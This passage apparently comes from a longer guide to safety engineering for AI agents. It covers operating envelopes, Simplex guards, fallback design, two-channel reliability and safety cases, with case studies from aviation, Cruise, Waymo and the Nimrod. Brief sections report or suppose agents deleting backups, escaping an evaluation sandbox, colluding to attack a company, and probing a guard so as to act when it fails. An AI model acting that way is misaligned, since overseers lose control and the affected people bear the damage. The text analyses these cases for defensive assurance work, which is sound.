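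The budget limits the agent's access to money, which bounds consequences more reliably than limiting the topics it may discuss. Enforcing a rule such as "do not discuss fraud" requires judging what each message means. The agent itself or another trained model usually makes that judgment, and a user may fool it by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Conventional software can enforce the budget without interpreting any text, by adding up the payments and refusing any that would exceed the limit. Engineers know how to specify and verify such a program.

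Access limits can also preserve the means of recovery. If PocketOS's agent had been unable to access the backups, the company would have lost some time but could have restored the data. An operator could define an agent's envelope as the states from which people can still repair the damage. This definition resembles the viability kernel, though without its mathematics.

An access limit fails if the software enforcing it can be breached. Agents broke into Hugging Face from an evaluation that was supposed to contain them, so a developer has to treat a capable agent as a possible attacker. And when an agent's only output is text for a person to read, there may be no access to restrict. *Human-AI Safety* describes an assistant whose instructions could lead someone to put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave. It suggests a filter that would predict the danger and change the wording to specify a microwave-safe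 bowl. The filter needs a model of how people respond to advice, which is much harder to validate than a stopping distance.

The developer of a foundation model cannot set these limits alone, because the customer decides which tools to connect and which accounts to open. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking which general claims about a model would be most useful to the people who build applications with it. A claim such as "this model cannot escape from a standard sandbox" would be very useful, but it would go out of date.

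### When a claimed inability expires

An agent is confined partly by what it cannot do, though this limit is easy to overlook. Suppose an operator confines an agent to a sandbox that a skilled attacker would need 40 hours to break, and the best models can complete 10-hour tasks of this kind about half the time. If the length of task they can complete at that success rate doubles every seven months, it will reach 40 hours in 14 months. If it doubles every four months, it will reach 40 hours in eight.

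Even eight months is too optimistic as an expiry date, because it is the date when an attempt succeeds half the time. If an attempt has only a 1% chance of success, and 100 copies each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets out is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The claim can also expire without a new model. A customer might connect a better tool, fine-tune the model, let it run for a day instead of an hour or start a thousand copies. A careful developer would therefore give the claim an expiry date and list the changes that would end it early. The IAEA similarly wants operators to review their limits periodically even if nobody has modified the plant, partly because equipment ages. AI agents need periodic review because people can discover how to get more out of the same system.

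### Widening the envelope in steps

Nobody can calculate the whole envelope of a new aircraft with confidence before it flies. According to *How to Train your Space Tester* (2022), test pilots begin in the "heart of the envelope", where the aircraft's behaviour is predictable, and move outwards. The limits they find become operating restrictions in the flight manual.

Flutter, a vibration in which the airflow adds energy to the wing's motion until the wing may break, sets one edge of an aircraft's operating envelope. Testers measure the damping, or how quickly vibrations die away, at each speed and watch for signs that vibrations are starting to persist. Mobility Engineering's *Flight Test System for Accurately Predicting Flutter* (2016) reports that the traditional practice keeps a 15% margin from the point where flutter may be near. The margin is necessary because damping can change abruptly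 with speed, so a trend from a few slower flights may give little warning.

Lind, Voracek and colleagues flew a small test wing on a fixture attached to an F-15, expanding its envelope over several flights. On the last flight, flutter destroyed the wing. The researchers were studying how to predict flutter and had used an expendable wing. Engineers can choose steps more safely by combining a model with the flight data. The "flutterometer", described in Tech Briefs, uses measurements from one test point to correct the model and estimate how far the next step can go.

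Better control can also widen the safe envelope. NASA (2023) reports flying the experimental X-56A aircraft faster than the speed at which flutter would otherwise begin, using active feedback to suppress it. The viability kernel grows when more effective controls are available. But the extra region is safe only while the feedback works, so a developer who relies on a guard to widen an AI agent's envelope also has to consider what happens in that region when the guard fails.

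When an operator widens an envelope, the old record can make the new region look safer than it is. Suppose a fleet of cars has driven 10 million km by day without a serious crash. The operator then allows night driving, and the fleet drives another million km without a serious crash. By the 3/*r* rule, the whole record supports a claim of less than one serious crash in about 3.7 million km. But if only 2% of the last million km was at night, the fleet has driven 20,000 km in the dark, which supports a claim of less than one serious crash in about 6,700 km of night driving.

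Burton and McDermid give a similar reason for using separate risk criteria in different driving scenarios: conditions vary so much that results from one part of the domain extrapolate poorly to another.

Short stages also provide little evidence that a system is safe enough. Suppose an operator wants a system that fails less than once in 100,000 hours, and widens the envelope after every 300 hours without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 hours, a hundred times too often, still has a 74% chance of getting through one stage and a 30% chance of getting through four in a row. After four successes the operator may feel that caution has worked, though the record hardly distinguishes the system from one that is far too dangerous.

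Even the size of a step is hard to define for an AI agent. A test pilot can fly 5% faster, but permission to delete a database can't be increased by a percentage. Operators can create smaller steps by letting the agent change a copy of the data first, or by requiring a person to approve each deletion. They can also gradually increase the agent's budget, its running time and the number of agents running together, though a group of agents may behave in ways that one agent does not.

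A trial period doesn't justify a weaker review, because an agent with a week's trial access to the only copy of the backups could delete them on the first day. The IAEA says a temporary change to a reactor's limits should get at least the same assessment and approval as a permanent one.

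## When can a fallback response be called safe?

An operating envelope protects people only if the system does something safe when it reaches the edge. In a safety case, the claim that a fallback response is safe breaks down into four smaller claims:

- Something detects that the system needs its fallback.
- It does so early enough for the fallback to finish.
- Control actually passes to the fallback.
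- The fallback takes the system to a safe state, by a safe route, and can keep it there for as long as necessary.

The chance that the fallback works is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having worked. If each is 99%, the product is 0.99⁴ ≈ 96%, so the fallback fails in about one in 25 emergencies. Engineers also have to estimate these probabilities for emergencies rather than normal operation. A switch that works in every monthly test may fail in an emergency if the fault that triggered the fallback also cut the switch's power.

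All four steps worked in an incident over Arizona in May 2016, which Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A student pilot passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The cockpit warnings and the instructor's three radio calls failed because they relied on the unconscious pilot to respond. An automatic system then calculated that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, a delay of three or four seconds would have used up that margin.

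### Systems that can stop and systems that can't

The fourth claim is easiest to defend for a system that may simply stop. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two systems from the 1980s that each ran a pair of separately written programs and compared the results. On the railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red to stop the trains if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a disagreement disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps. The aircraft had to keep flying, so the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without that system.

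Most systems fall somewhere between these two, because they can stop for a while:

| System | Fallback | How long it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Railway signal | Turn red | Hours, at the cost of delays |
| Insulin pump | Switch off | Until the patient's blood sugar rises too far |
| Delivery drone | Hover | Until the battery runs low |
| Driverless car | Stop in its lane | Perhaps a few minutes on a busy street |
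| Airliner autopilot | Hand over to the pilots | Until they land, if they can fly the aircraft |

A system that must keep working needs a second way of doing its job, such as flying an aircraft or pacing a heart. This fallback can be much cruder than the primary method. According to Rueß, current safety practice usually relies on a human operator as the last resort. That can fail because the human may be the faulty component, as in the F-16 emergency.

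### Using a simple controller to protect against a complex one

The usual design for a guard with its own fallback is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with list sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts the list. A small verified program prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the answer is late or wrong, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct regardless of what did the fast sorting.

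A single command to an aircraft's rudder is usually hard to check on its own, so the decision module checks where the command would take the system and whether the simple controller could still recover from there. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits forever. Like an operating envelope, this set of states needs a margin for delay at its edge, so a common rule is to switch to the simple controller as soon as the system could leave the set before the next check.

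For example, suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. At full flow the level rises by 1 cm a second, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. With the valve open, the tank is recoverable only up to 9.8 metres. If the decision module checks every 5 seconds, it has to start closing the valve at 9.75 metres. A switch set at 9.9 metres would be below the 10-metre limit, but the tank would still overflow.

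A big advantage of this design for trained systems is that the simple controller doesn't have to match the advanced one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to controllers that use neural networks and requires only that the fallback maintain or recover safety. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the verification of the guard when the main controller changes. Retraining would otherwise invalidate most of the earlier evidence.

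Engineers must still verify the rest of the arrangement. Sha lists three properties: faults in the complex part can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite the faults the designers allowed for. Sharing equipment between the two parts threatens all three properties. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how an operating system fault can crash the decision module or the safe controller, after which the guarantee no longer holds. Sha's group was working on putting the simple part on a separate chip, where such faults couldn't reach it.

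Some systems are too complicated to verify even a simple controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks during operation. The system always keeps a short recovery plan that it has already checked. It accepts a new command only if a recovery plan starting from wherever the command leads also passes a check. Otherwise, it carries out the old plan. In the paper's simulations, neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

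### The aviation standard

The international standards body ASTM turns these ideas into requirements, mainly for unmanned aircraft, in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. The standard surrounds the complex function with an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. All of these need assurance at the level the safety assessment requires.

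The standard defines where the protection counts:

coverage = (conditions where some monitor works) ∩ (conditions where some recovery function works).

Suppose a delivery drone's monitor works in 95% of its flying hours, because ice sometimes blocks a sensor, and its emergency landing works in 90%, because there is nowhere to land in the city centre. Both work in 90% of flying hours if ice forms only over the city centre, but in 85% if the two problems never coincide. ASTM requires designers to determine this combined coverage and keep the aircraft within the covered conditions, so an operator can't count the monitor as protection over the city centre.

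Other requirements correspond closely to the four claims. Designers must account for every delay from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. They must prevent dangerous jolts when control switches, and make sure the recovery function is ready when the monitor selects it. If there are several recovery functions, designers need a rule for choosing one, such as picking the one with the lowest risk. ASTM also advises designers to prevent "chattering", in which the system keeps switching back and forth.

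ASTM warns designers against using a guard to make up for a poor complex function, and Hobbs and colleagues also want some confidence in the main controller. As with the relief valves, the accident rate depends on how often the protection is needed. If a software update makes a network breach its limits ten times as often, the accident rate also rises tenfold, even though the guard works as well as before.

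### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

A second complex program could serve as the fallback instead of something simpler. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment they reported in full in 1986. Students at the universities of Virginia and California wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with each other, accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and then ran it on a million more.

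Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would have produced if the failures had been independent. One program from Virginia failed 323 times, and one from California failed on every one of those tests. Although the Californian program was more than 99.9% reliable, it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginian one.

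The programmers had not copied each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment used students, short programs and a single problem, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The study still shows that separate teams are no guarantee of independent failures, and there is a simple reason to expect the same elsewhere. Suppose 1 demand in 100 is hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none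 of the easy ones. Each fails once in 1,000 demands overall. On a hard demand, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, so they fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands, or 1 in 10,000.

The two programs fail together a hundred times more often than they would if their failures were independent, although on any given demand neither program's failure affects the other's. In general, the probability of a joint failure is the product of the two failure probabilities plus the covariance of the difficulty. This covariance, which engineers rarely know, measures how far the same demands are difficult for both programs.

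Language models have made it easy to produce extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many programs from one specification. This could improve reliability on average, but versions from the same model share its training, which seems a poor basis for claiming that they are independent.

### A channel that may be perfect

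In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) justify multiplying the probability that channel A fails by the probability that channel B contains a fault. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is simple enough that it may contain no faults, in which case it will never fail. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state, as at Sizewell B, where the computerised protection has about 100,000 lines of code and the hard-wired backup is much simpler.

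Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it has a fault that would make it fail on at least one demand. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
= *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

The first line holds because a perfect B never fails. It also assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, which covers any tendency for the two to fail on the same demands. The last line holds because, once *p*<sub>A</sub> is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on this particular demand.

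If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Assessors can estimate A's failure rate from realistic tests, and the chance that B is imperfect from proofs, reviews and tests without failures.

The two channels may still share a sensor or a mistaken requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for such common causes, which makes the bound

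*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

One suggested cautious value for *C* is 1 in 100,000, in line with the limit that British nuclear assessors use. The system then fails about once in 50,000 demands. If engineers reduced each channel's probability of failure to 1 in 10,000, the product of the two probabilities would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the system would still fail about once in 100,000 demands.

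The assessors' doubts about A and B can also be linked. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the developers were careless, in which case A fails once in 100 demands and B has a 1 in 10 chance of being imperfect. Otherwise both numbers are practically zero. On average *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 in 1,000 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 1 in 100, as before. But the average of their product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the result of multiplying the two averages. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, deal with linked doubts through a rule that Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for *p*<sub>B</sub>, can be at least 85% sure that the system fails at most once in 100 million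 demands, but the remaining doubt of up to 15% is large for a safety case.

This is one of the best arguments for putting a simple guard beside a neural network, because it needs no explanation of how the network works. It is weaker for a capable AI agent. A pump or a vision system doesn't behave differently because its guard has a fault, but an agent might attempt a forbidden action mainly when it has found that the guard won't stop it. The probability that A fails, given that B is imperfect, could then be much higher than *p*<sub>A</sub>. At worst it is 1, which weakens the bound from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Besides separate evidence about the agent and the guard, the developer would need evidence that the agent can't probe the guard.

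### What false alarms cost

A guard can also act when nothing is wrong, and a second channel brings a second source of false alarms. Suppose dangerous situations arise *d* times an hour and the guard misses a fraction *p* of them. It raises *f* false alarms an hour. If a missed danger does harm *c*₁ and an unnecessary fallback does harm *c*₂, the guard prevents more harm than it causes only when

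*f* × *c*₂ < *d* × (1 − *p*) × *c*₁.

Suppose dangerous situations arise once every 10,000 hours and a guard catches 99% of them. If an unnecessary fallback does a thousandth as much harm as a missed danger, the guard is worth having with up to about one false alarm every 10 hours. If it does a tenth as much harm, the limit is about one every 1,000 hours. A fallback with harmful side effects therefore needs a much more accurate trigger. These limits are only break-even points, and a good guard should do much better.

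Littlewood and Rushby describe a fallback response that did nearly disastrous harm. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees a second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while, when they needed them most. The monitor worked as designed, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault.

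Designers can also go too far in suppressing false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on the way from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computers that should have moved the fuel were faulty. A separate device was monitoring the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both fuel computers had failed completely. Littlewood and Rushby, who think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given a reliable warning much earlier in the flight.

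False alarms also depend on how well engineers know which states are recoverable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this knowledge limits the switching rule. An engineer who isn't sure whether the tank is recoverable at 9.8 metres has to switch to the fallback earlier, which interrupts normal filling more often.

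### A pedestrian in San Francisco

In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco by carrying out its fallback, which was to pull over to the side of the road. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked hard, but it hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h.

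The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Its software responded to side impacts by pulling over, out of traffic. The car had detected the collision in time, and control had passed to the manoeuvre the software selected. The side of the road may have been a good place to stop. The failure was in the choice of fallback and the route to the safe state, because the software no longer registered that a person was under the car.

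The choice depended on the same perception that had just gone wrong, which is a common cause of the kind that *C* represents. A simpler rule would have been to stay still after any collision with a person, or with anything the car couldn't identify. Staying still can also be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, so a designer has to compare the hazards of moving with those of stopping.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*r* rule, testers would have needed to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to rule out such rates. An analyst could have found the hazard in an afternoon by asking what might be under the car when it pulls over.

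### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. They blocked other traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

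Stopping to ask staff for help is a sensible fallback for one car on an ordinary day. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 staff take 30 seconds to answer each request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If one car asks, it waits half a minute. If 500 cars ask at almost the same moment, the last one waits more than 12 minutes. Testing a single car would not reveal this delay, however many dark signals the car crossed.

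The safe state failed because the cars couldn't leave it quickly enough. Bloomfield and Rushby treat recovery from a safe state as a separate step that designers must plan. They also warn that resilience measures should loosen the links between a system's parts. Here the request for help tightened those links by putting cars that otherwise drove independently into one queue.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests for human help, but it also removes some human checks, so the company has to show that the cars handle those junctions well without help. A fleet also needs fleet-wide safety requirements, such as a maximum number of cars stopped in the road in one district. Operators can then test whether the fallback still works when hundreds of vehicles need it at once. Trading halts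 are designed to work for many participants simultaneously.

### What is a safe state for an AI agent?

AI systems that only talk are the easiest to stop. Rueß recalls that when Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting abuse in 2016, the company took it offline. An agent in the middle of a task is harder to stop. If an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and a guard finds a fault halfway through, stopping the agent leaves the records split between the two databases.

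Pausing an agent partway through moving orders to a new database prevents further mistakes, but new orders may then go to one database while the staff look in the other. The pause is safe only if the half-finished state is safe. Engineers can arrange this by splitting the work into small batches, each of which either finishes completely or has no effect, and by keeping the old database in use until the last batch has passed its checks. Conventional database software already works this way. The agent's operator has to choose the stopping points before the task starts.

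Undoing the work requires a record of every change and a copy of what was there before, and it becomes harder with time. If customers have placed orders in the new database since the move began, restoring last night's copy would delete those orders. Some actions can't be reversed, though a company can apologise for an email or ask for a payment back. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as an example of harm from which there is no recovery.

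Handing over to people works if they have the time, the skills and an accurate account of what happened. If one faulty update stops 200 agents, and each of five engineers needs 20 minutes to understand one agent's task, they will take more than 13 hours to get through them all. This is the same problem as the queue of taxis. The account should also come from a log that separate software keeps, because the operator no longer trusts the agent.

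Reverting to an earlier AI model keeps the service running, much like switching to the secondary flight controls on a Boeing 777. Sha explains that these controls were based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The newer controls are supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the older ones can handle. An earlier AI model, by contrast, may have been in use for only a few months, and it probably shares training data and some faults with its successor. It may also be unable to continue the newer model's work, for example if it can't follow the code. If a corrupted document or a badly configured tool caused the newer model's mistake, the earlier model may repeat it.

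The Boeing rule would still be useful for agents. An operator who plans to fall back on an older model, or on the company's own staff, should give the new agent only work that the fallback could take over at any point. Otherwise the agent can take the company into a position from which its only fallback can't recover. This restriction gives up some of the benefit of a more capable agent.

Operators could also adapt the method of Mehmood and colleagues, and let an agent act only when a way to recover from the result has already been checked. Before the agent deletes the old database, conventional software would restore the backup on a spare machine and compare the records. The agent could then delete the database, and the operator would know how to recover it. No fallback can be called safe for an action that can't be undone, such as publishing a confidential file. For such an action, the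 safety case has to show that the agent won't take it by mistake, or can't take it at all.

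## How are doubts about the argument itself found and weighed?

A safety case can describe a sensible envelope, guard and fallback and still be wrong because its writers missed something. Assurance uncertainty means not knowing whether an assurance argument is complete and valid. Engineers have learned a lot about it from a military aircraft whose finished safety case overlooked an obvious fire risk.

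### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed pipe that was at about 400 degrees. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* describe a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

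*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it did not properly deal with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. Auditors of military safety cases tended to check that the right process had been followed without asking whether the argument was any good.

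Critics can cite the Nimrod as proof that safety cases create false confidence, while defenders can cite the review's conclusion that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave accepted both points. He thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous", but he still called the method invaluable. He wanted shorter documents, written in-house with the help of front-line staff, and a new name, "Risk Cases", to discourage authors from assuming that the system is safe.

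### Are safety cases built to persuade?

Nancy Leveson made the best-known general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main charge, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias. People seek evidence for what they already believe and tend to ignore evidence against it. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe starts from that conclusion. The pressure to overlook contrary evidence grows if the engineer writes the case after the design is finished, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix.

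The bias may also spread to regulators. In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), Andrew Rae reported Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same problem. The question is fair, but aviation isn't immune, since certification didn't catch Boeing's wrong severity rating for MCAS.

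Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that Leveson gave no source for this and that the North Sea data don't support it. Wilkinson answers the charge of bias by pointing to the role of a strong regulator who challenges every case. Prescriptive rules face a similar problem, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Wilkinson also cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations so rigorously before writing one.

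Wilkinson had helped to develop the offshore regime, so this isn't a neutral view. The North Sea figures start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they can't show what changed when it did. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work in the field, but in *Safety Cases* they still find little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve. They point out that most other safety activities lack such evidence too, and that companies rarely publish their cases or allow controlled comparisons. They think it is more useful to ask whether the same money would buy more safety if spent on something else.

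The available evidence therefore doesn't establish that safety cases raise or lower accident rates. The charge of bias is better supported, since both sides accept that bias is a real danger. Warning people about it has not been enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors has an appendix on the lessons of the Nimrod. Yet in November 2025 an official review described Britain's nuclear sector as preoccupied with paperwork at the expense of real safety, according to Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*.

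### Making doubt part of the case

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed one remedy, which is to keep the reasons for safety apart from the reasons for believing them. The safety argument contains only claims about how hazards arise and what controls them. A separate confidence argument covers every point where a reader has to trust the author that the lower claims support the higher one, that the context is right, or that the evidence is good enough. For the insulin pump's dose tests, it would include the reasons why readers needn't worry that the testers used an earlier version of the pump.

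A confidence argument also has to list what its writers don't know. Hawkins and colleagues treat each gap as a place where evidence against the system might exist undiscovered. For example, if nobody has checked a program for endless loops, the writers should ask how likely such a check would be to find one.

A defeater turns a doubt of this kind into a statement that someone has to answer. Some defeaters deny the claim itself, and others deny only that the evidence supports it. Hawkins asks developers to look for defeaters each time they break a claim down, instead of leaving this to a reviewer at the end. For the top level of the pump's case, that produces the following:

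| Defeater | Response |
|---|---|
| The design document may not match the pump as manufactured | Add a confidence argument about how the company keeps the document accurate |
| Someone may modify the pump and make it unsafe | Reject the doubt, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof |
| Hospital staff may not follow the user's guide | Require evidence from hospitals that they do |
| The hazard log may be incomplete | Justify the method behind the log, and monitor pumps in use for new hazards |
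| Patients have had allergic reactions to pump materials, and the log omits this | Add the hazard to the log |

The last response isn't enough on its own. The case now needs a fourth claim, about allergic reactions. The omission is also a reason to trust the rest of the log less. Hawkins recommends leaving answered defeaters in the document so that later readers can see which doubts have been considered.

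Engineers can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe. In an eliminative argument, they try to refute every reason for believing that claim. In a counter-case, someone builds the best available argument for it. A counter-case for the Nimrod could have been very short: fuel leaks, the pipe is hot enough to ignite it, and nothing in that bay would put out the fire.

These methods still depend on somebody thinking of the right doubt. A method biologists use to count fish, by catching some of them twice, can give a rough estimate of how many doubts are missing. Suppose one team finds 20 defeaters and a second team, working separately, finds 15, including 10 that the first team found. The first team seems to catch about two-thirds of all defeaters, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. If the lists had only three defeaters in common,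 the estimate would be 100, with 68 still missing. A large overlap is less reassuring than it looks, though, because two teams with the same training may miss the same things, as the programmers who wrote the 27 anti-missile programs did.

### Assurance 2.0 and its standard of proof

Assurance 2.0 combines several of these remedies. It keeps the five kinds of argument step from CAE and attaches side-claims to them. The dose figures in this example are invented:

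| Step | Example for the pump | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | "Adequately safe" becomes "every hazard is ALARP" | ALARP is the right standard here |
| Decomposition | One claim for each hazard | The log lists every hazard, and the case covers them in combination |
| Calculation | The motor delivers up to 3% too much and the cartridge adds up to 1%, so the dose is at most 4.1% too high | Nothing else affects the dose |
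| Substitution | A result for pumps on the bench becomes one for pumps in use | The two are the same in every way that affects the dose |
| Evidence incorporation | The tests took place and gave these results | The instruments were accurate |

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the side-claim and lower claims are. They argue that if those claims merely suggest the conclusion, either the reasoning is faulty or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

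Writing an assumption such as "The log lists every hazard" as a side-claim lets a reviewer see exactly what the author is relying on and attach a defeater to it. The assumption remains just as doubtful as when it was unwritten.

The finished case must be indefeasible, meaning that the assessors have considered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Some doubts can stay open as residual risks if the assessors are confident that they would not change it. This standard also gives the authors a point at which to stop looking for doubts, which they could otherwise keep inventing forever.

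Combining these doubts into one number is difficult. Suppose a case depends on 50 claims and the assessor is 99% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 claims are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the worst case the doubts add up, which leaves 50%. Researchers have proposed many subtler calculations, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway cast doubt on many of them.

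### Can an emergent system meet the standard?

Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their account mainly for conventional systems, where near-complete understanding gives assessors a reason to stop looking for doubts. Mechanics and physiology, for example, limit the ways an insulin pump can hurt someone. Assessors probably have no such reason to stop when the claim is that a large trained model will behave safely wherever people use it, because nobody has a theory that limits the ways a large network can go wrong.

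Some fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o seemed well behaved until researchers asked them to answer as Python text. That one result would have changed the decision of an assessor who had approved one of these models. A careful assessor might have thought of the test, since the bad training data was Python code, but there are countless other formats, and nobody can say which of them matter.

The standard also depends heavily on what assessors count as "credible". Before July 2026, an assessor might well have dismissed the idea that supposedly isolated agents would set up a message board and attack another company together. Assessors who judge credibility by past experience will fail to anticipate what new abilities make possible.

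Narrower claims are more likely to have indefeasible support. The claim that a customer service agent cannot pay out more than £20,000 a day depends on a small, verifiable program and the security of the account that program controls, whereas the claim that the agent will never try to help a fraudster depends on the neural network. An author who wants indefeasible support should make the top claim depend on claims of the first kind, not the second.

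That isn't always possible. If the agent gives medical advice, for example, a spending limit can't contain the harm. The honest course is then to leave the doubts about the network in the assurance case as open defeaters, so the decision-maker can see that the standard has not been met.

### How much should a passed test change anyone's mind?

Assessors who can't remove a doubt can still ask how far the evidence reduces it. A belief can be strong for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The people who already thought the Nimrod was safe, for example, would have been confident with or without the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest measuring how much a piece of evidence adds to what the assessor already believed, and how well it distinguishes the claim from its opposite.

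The likelihood ratio does the second job. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used its logarithm to weigh evidence when they were breaking codes in the Second World War. For a test result,

odds of "safe" after a pass = odds before × (chance that a safe system passes ÷ chance that an unsafe system passes).

Suppose a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and an unsafe one passes 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1. An assessor who began with even odds now has odds of 1.1 to 1, which is a probability of 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 52%. Everything depends on how often unsafe systems pass:

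| An unsafe system passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in "safe" after a pass | Belief in "safe" after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 1 | 50% | 50% |
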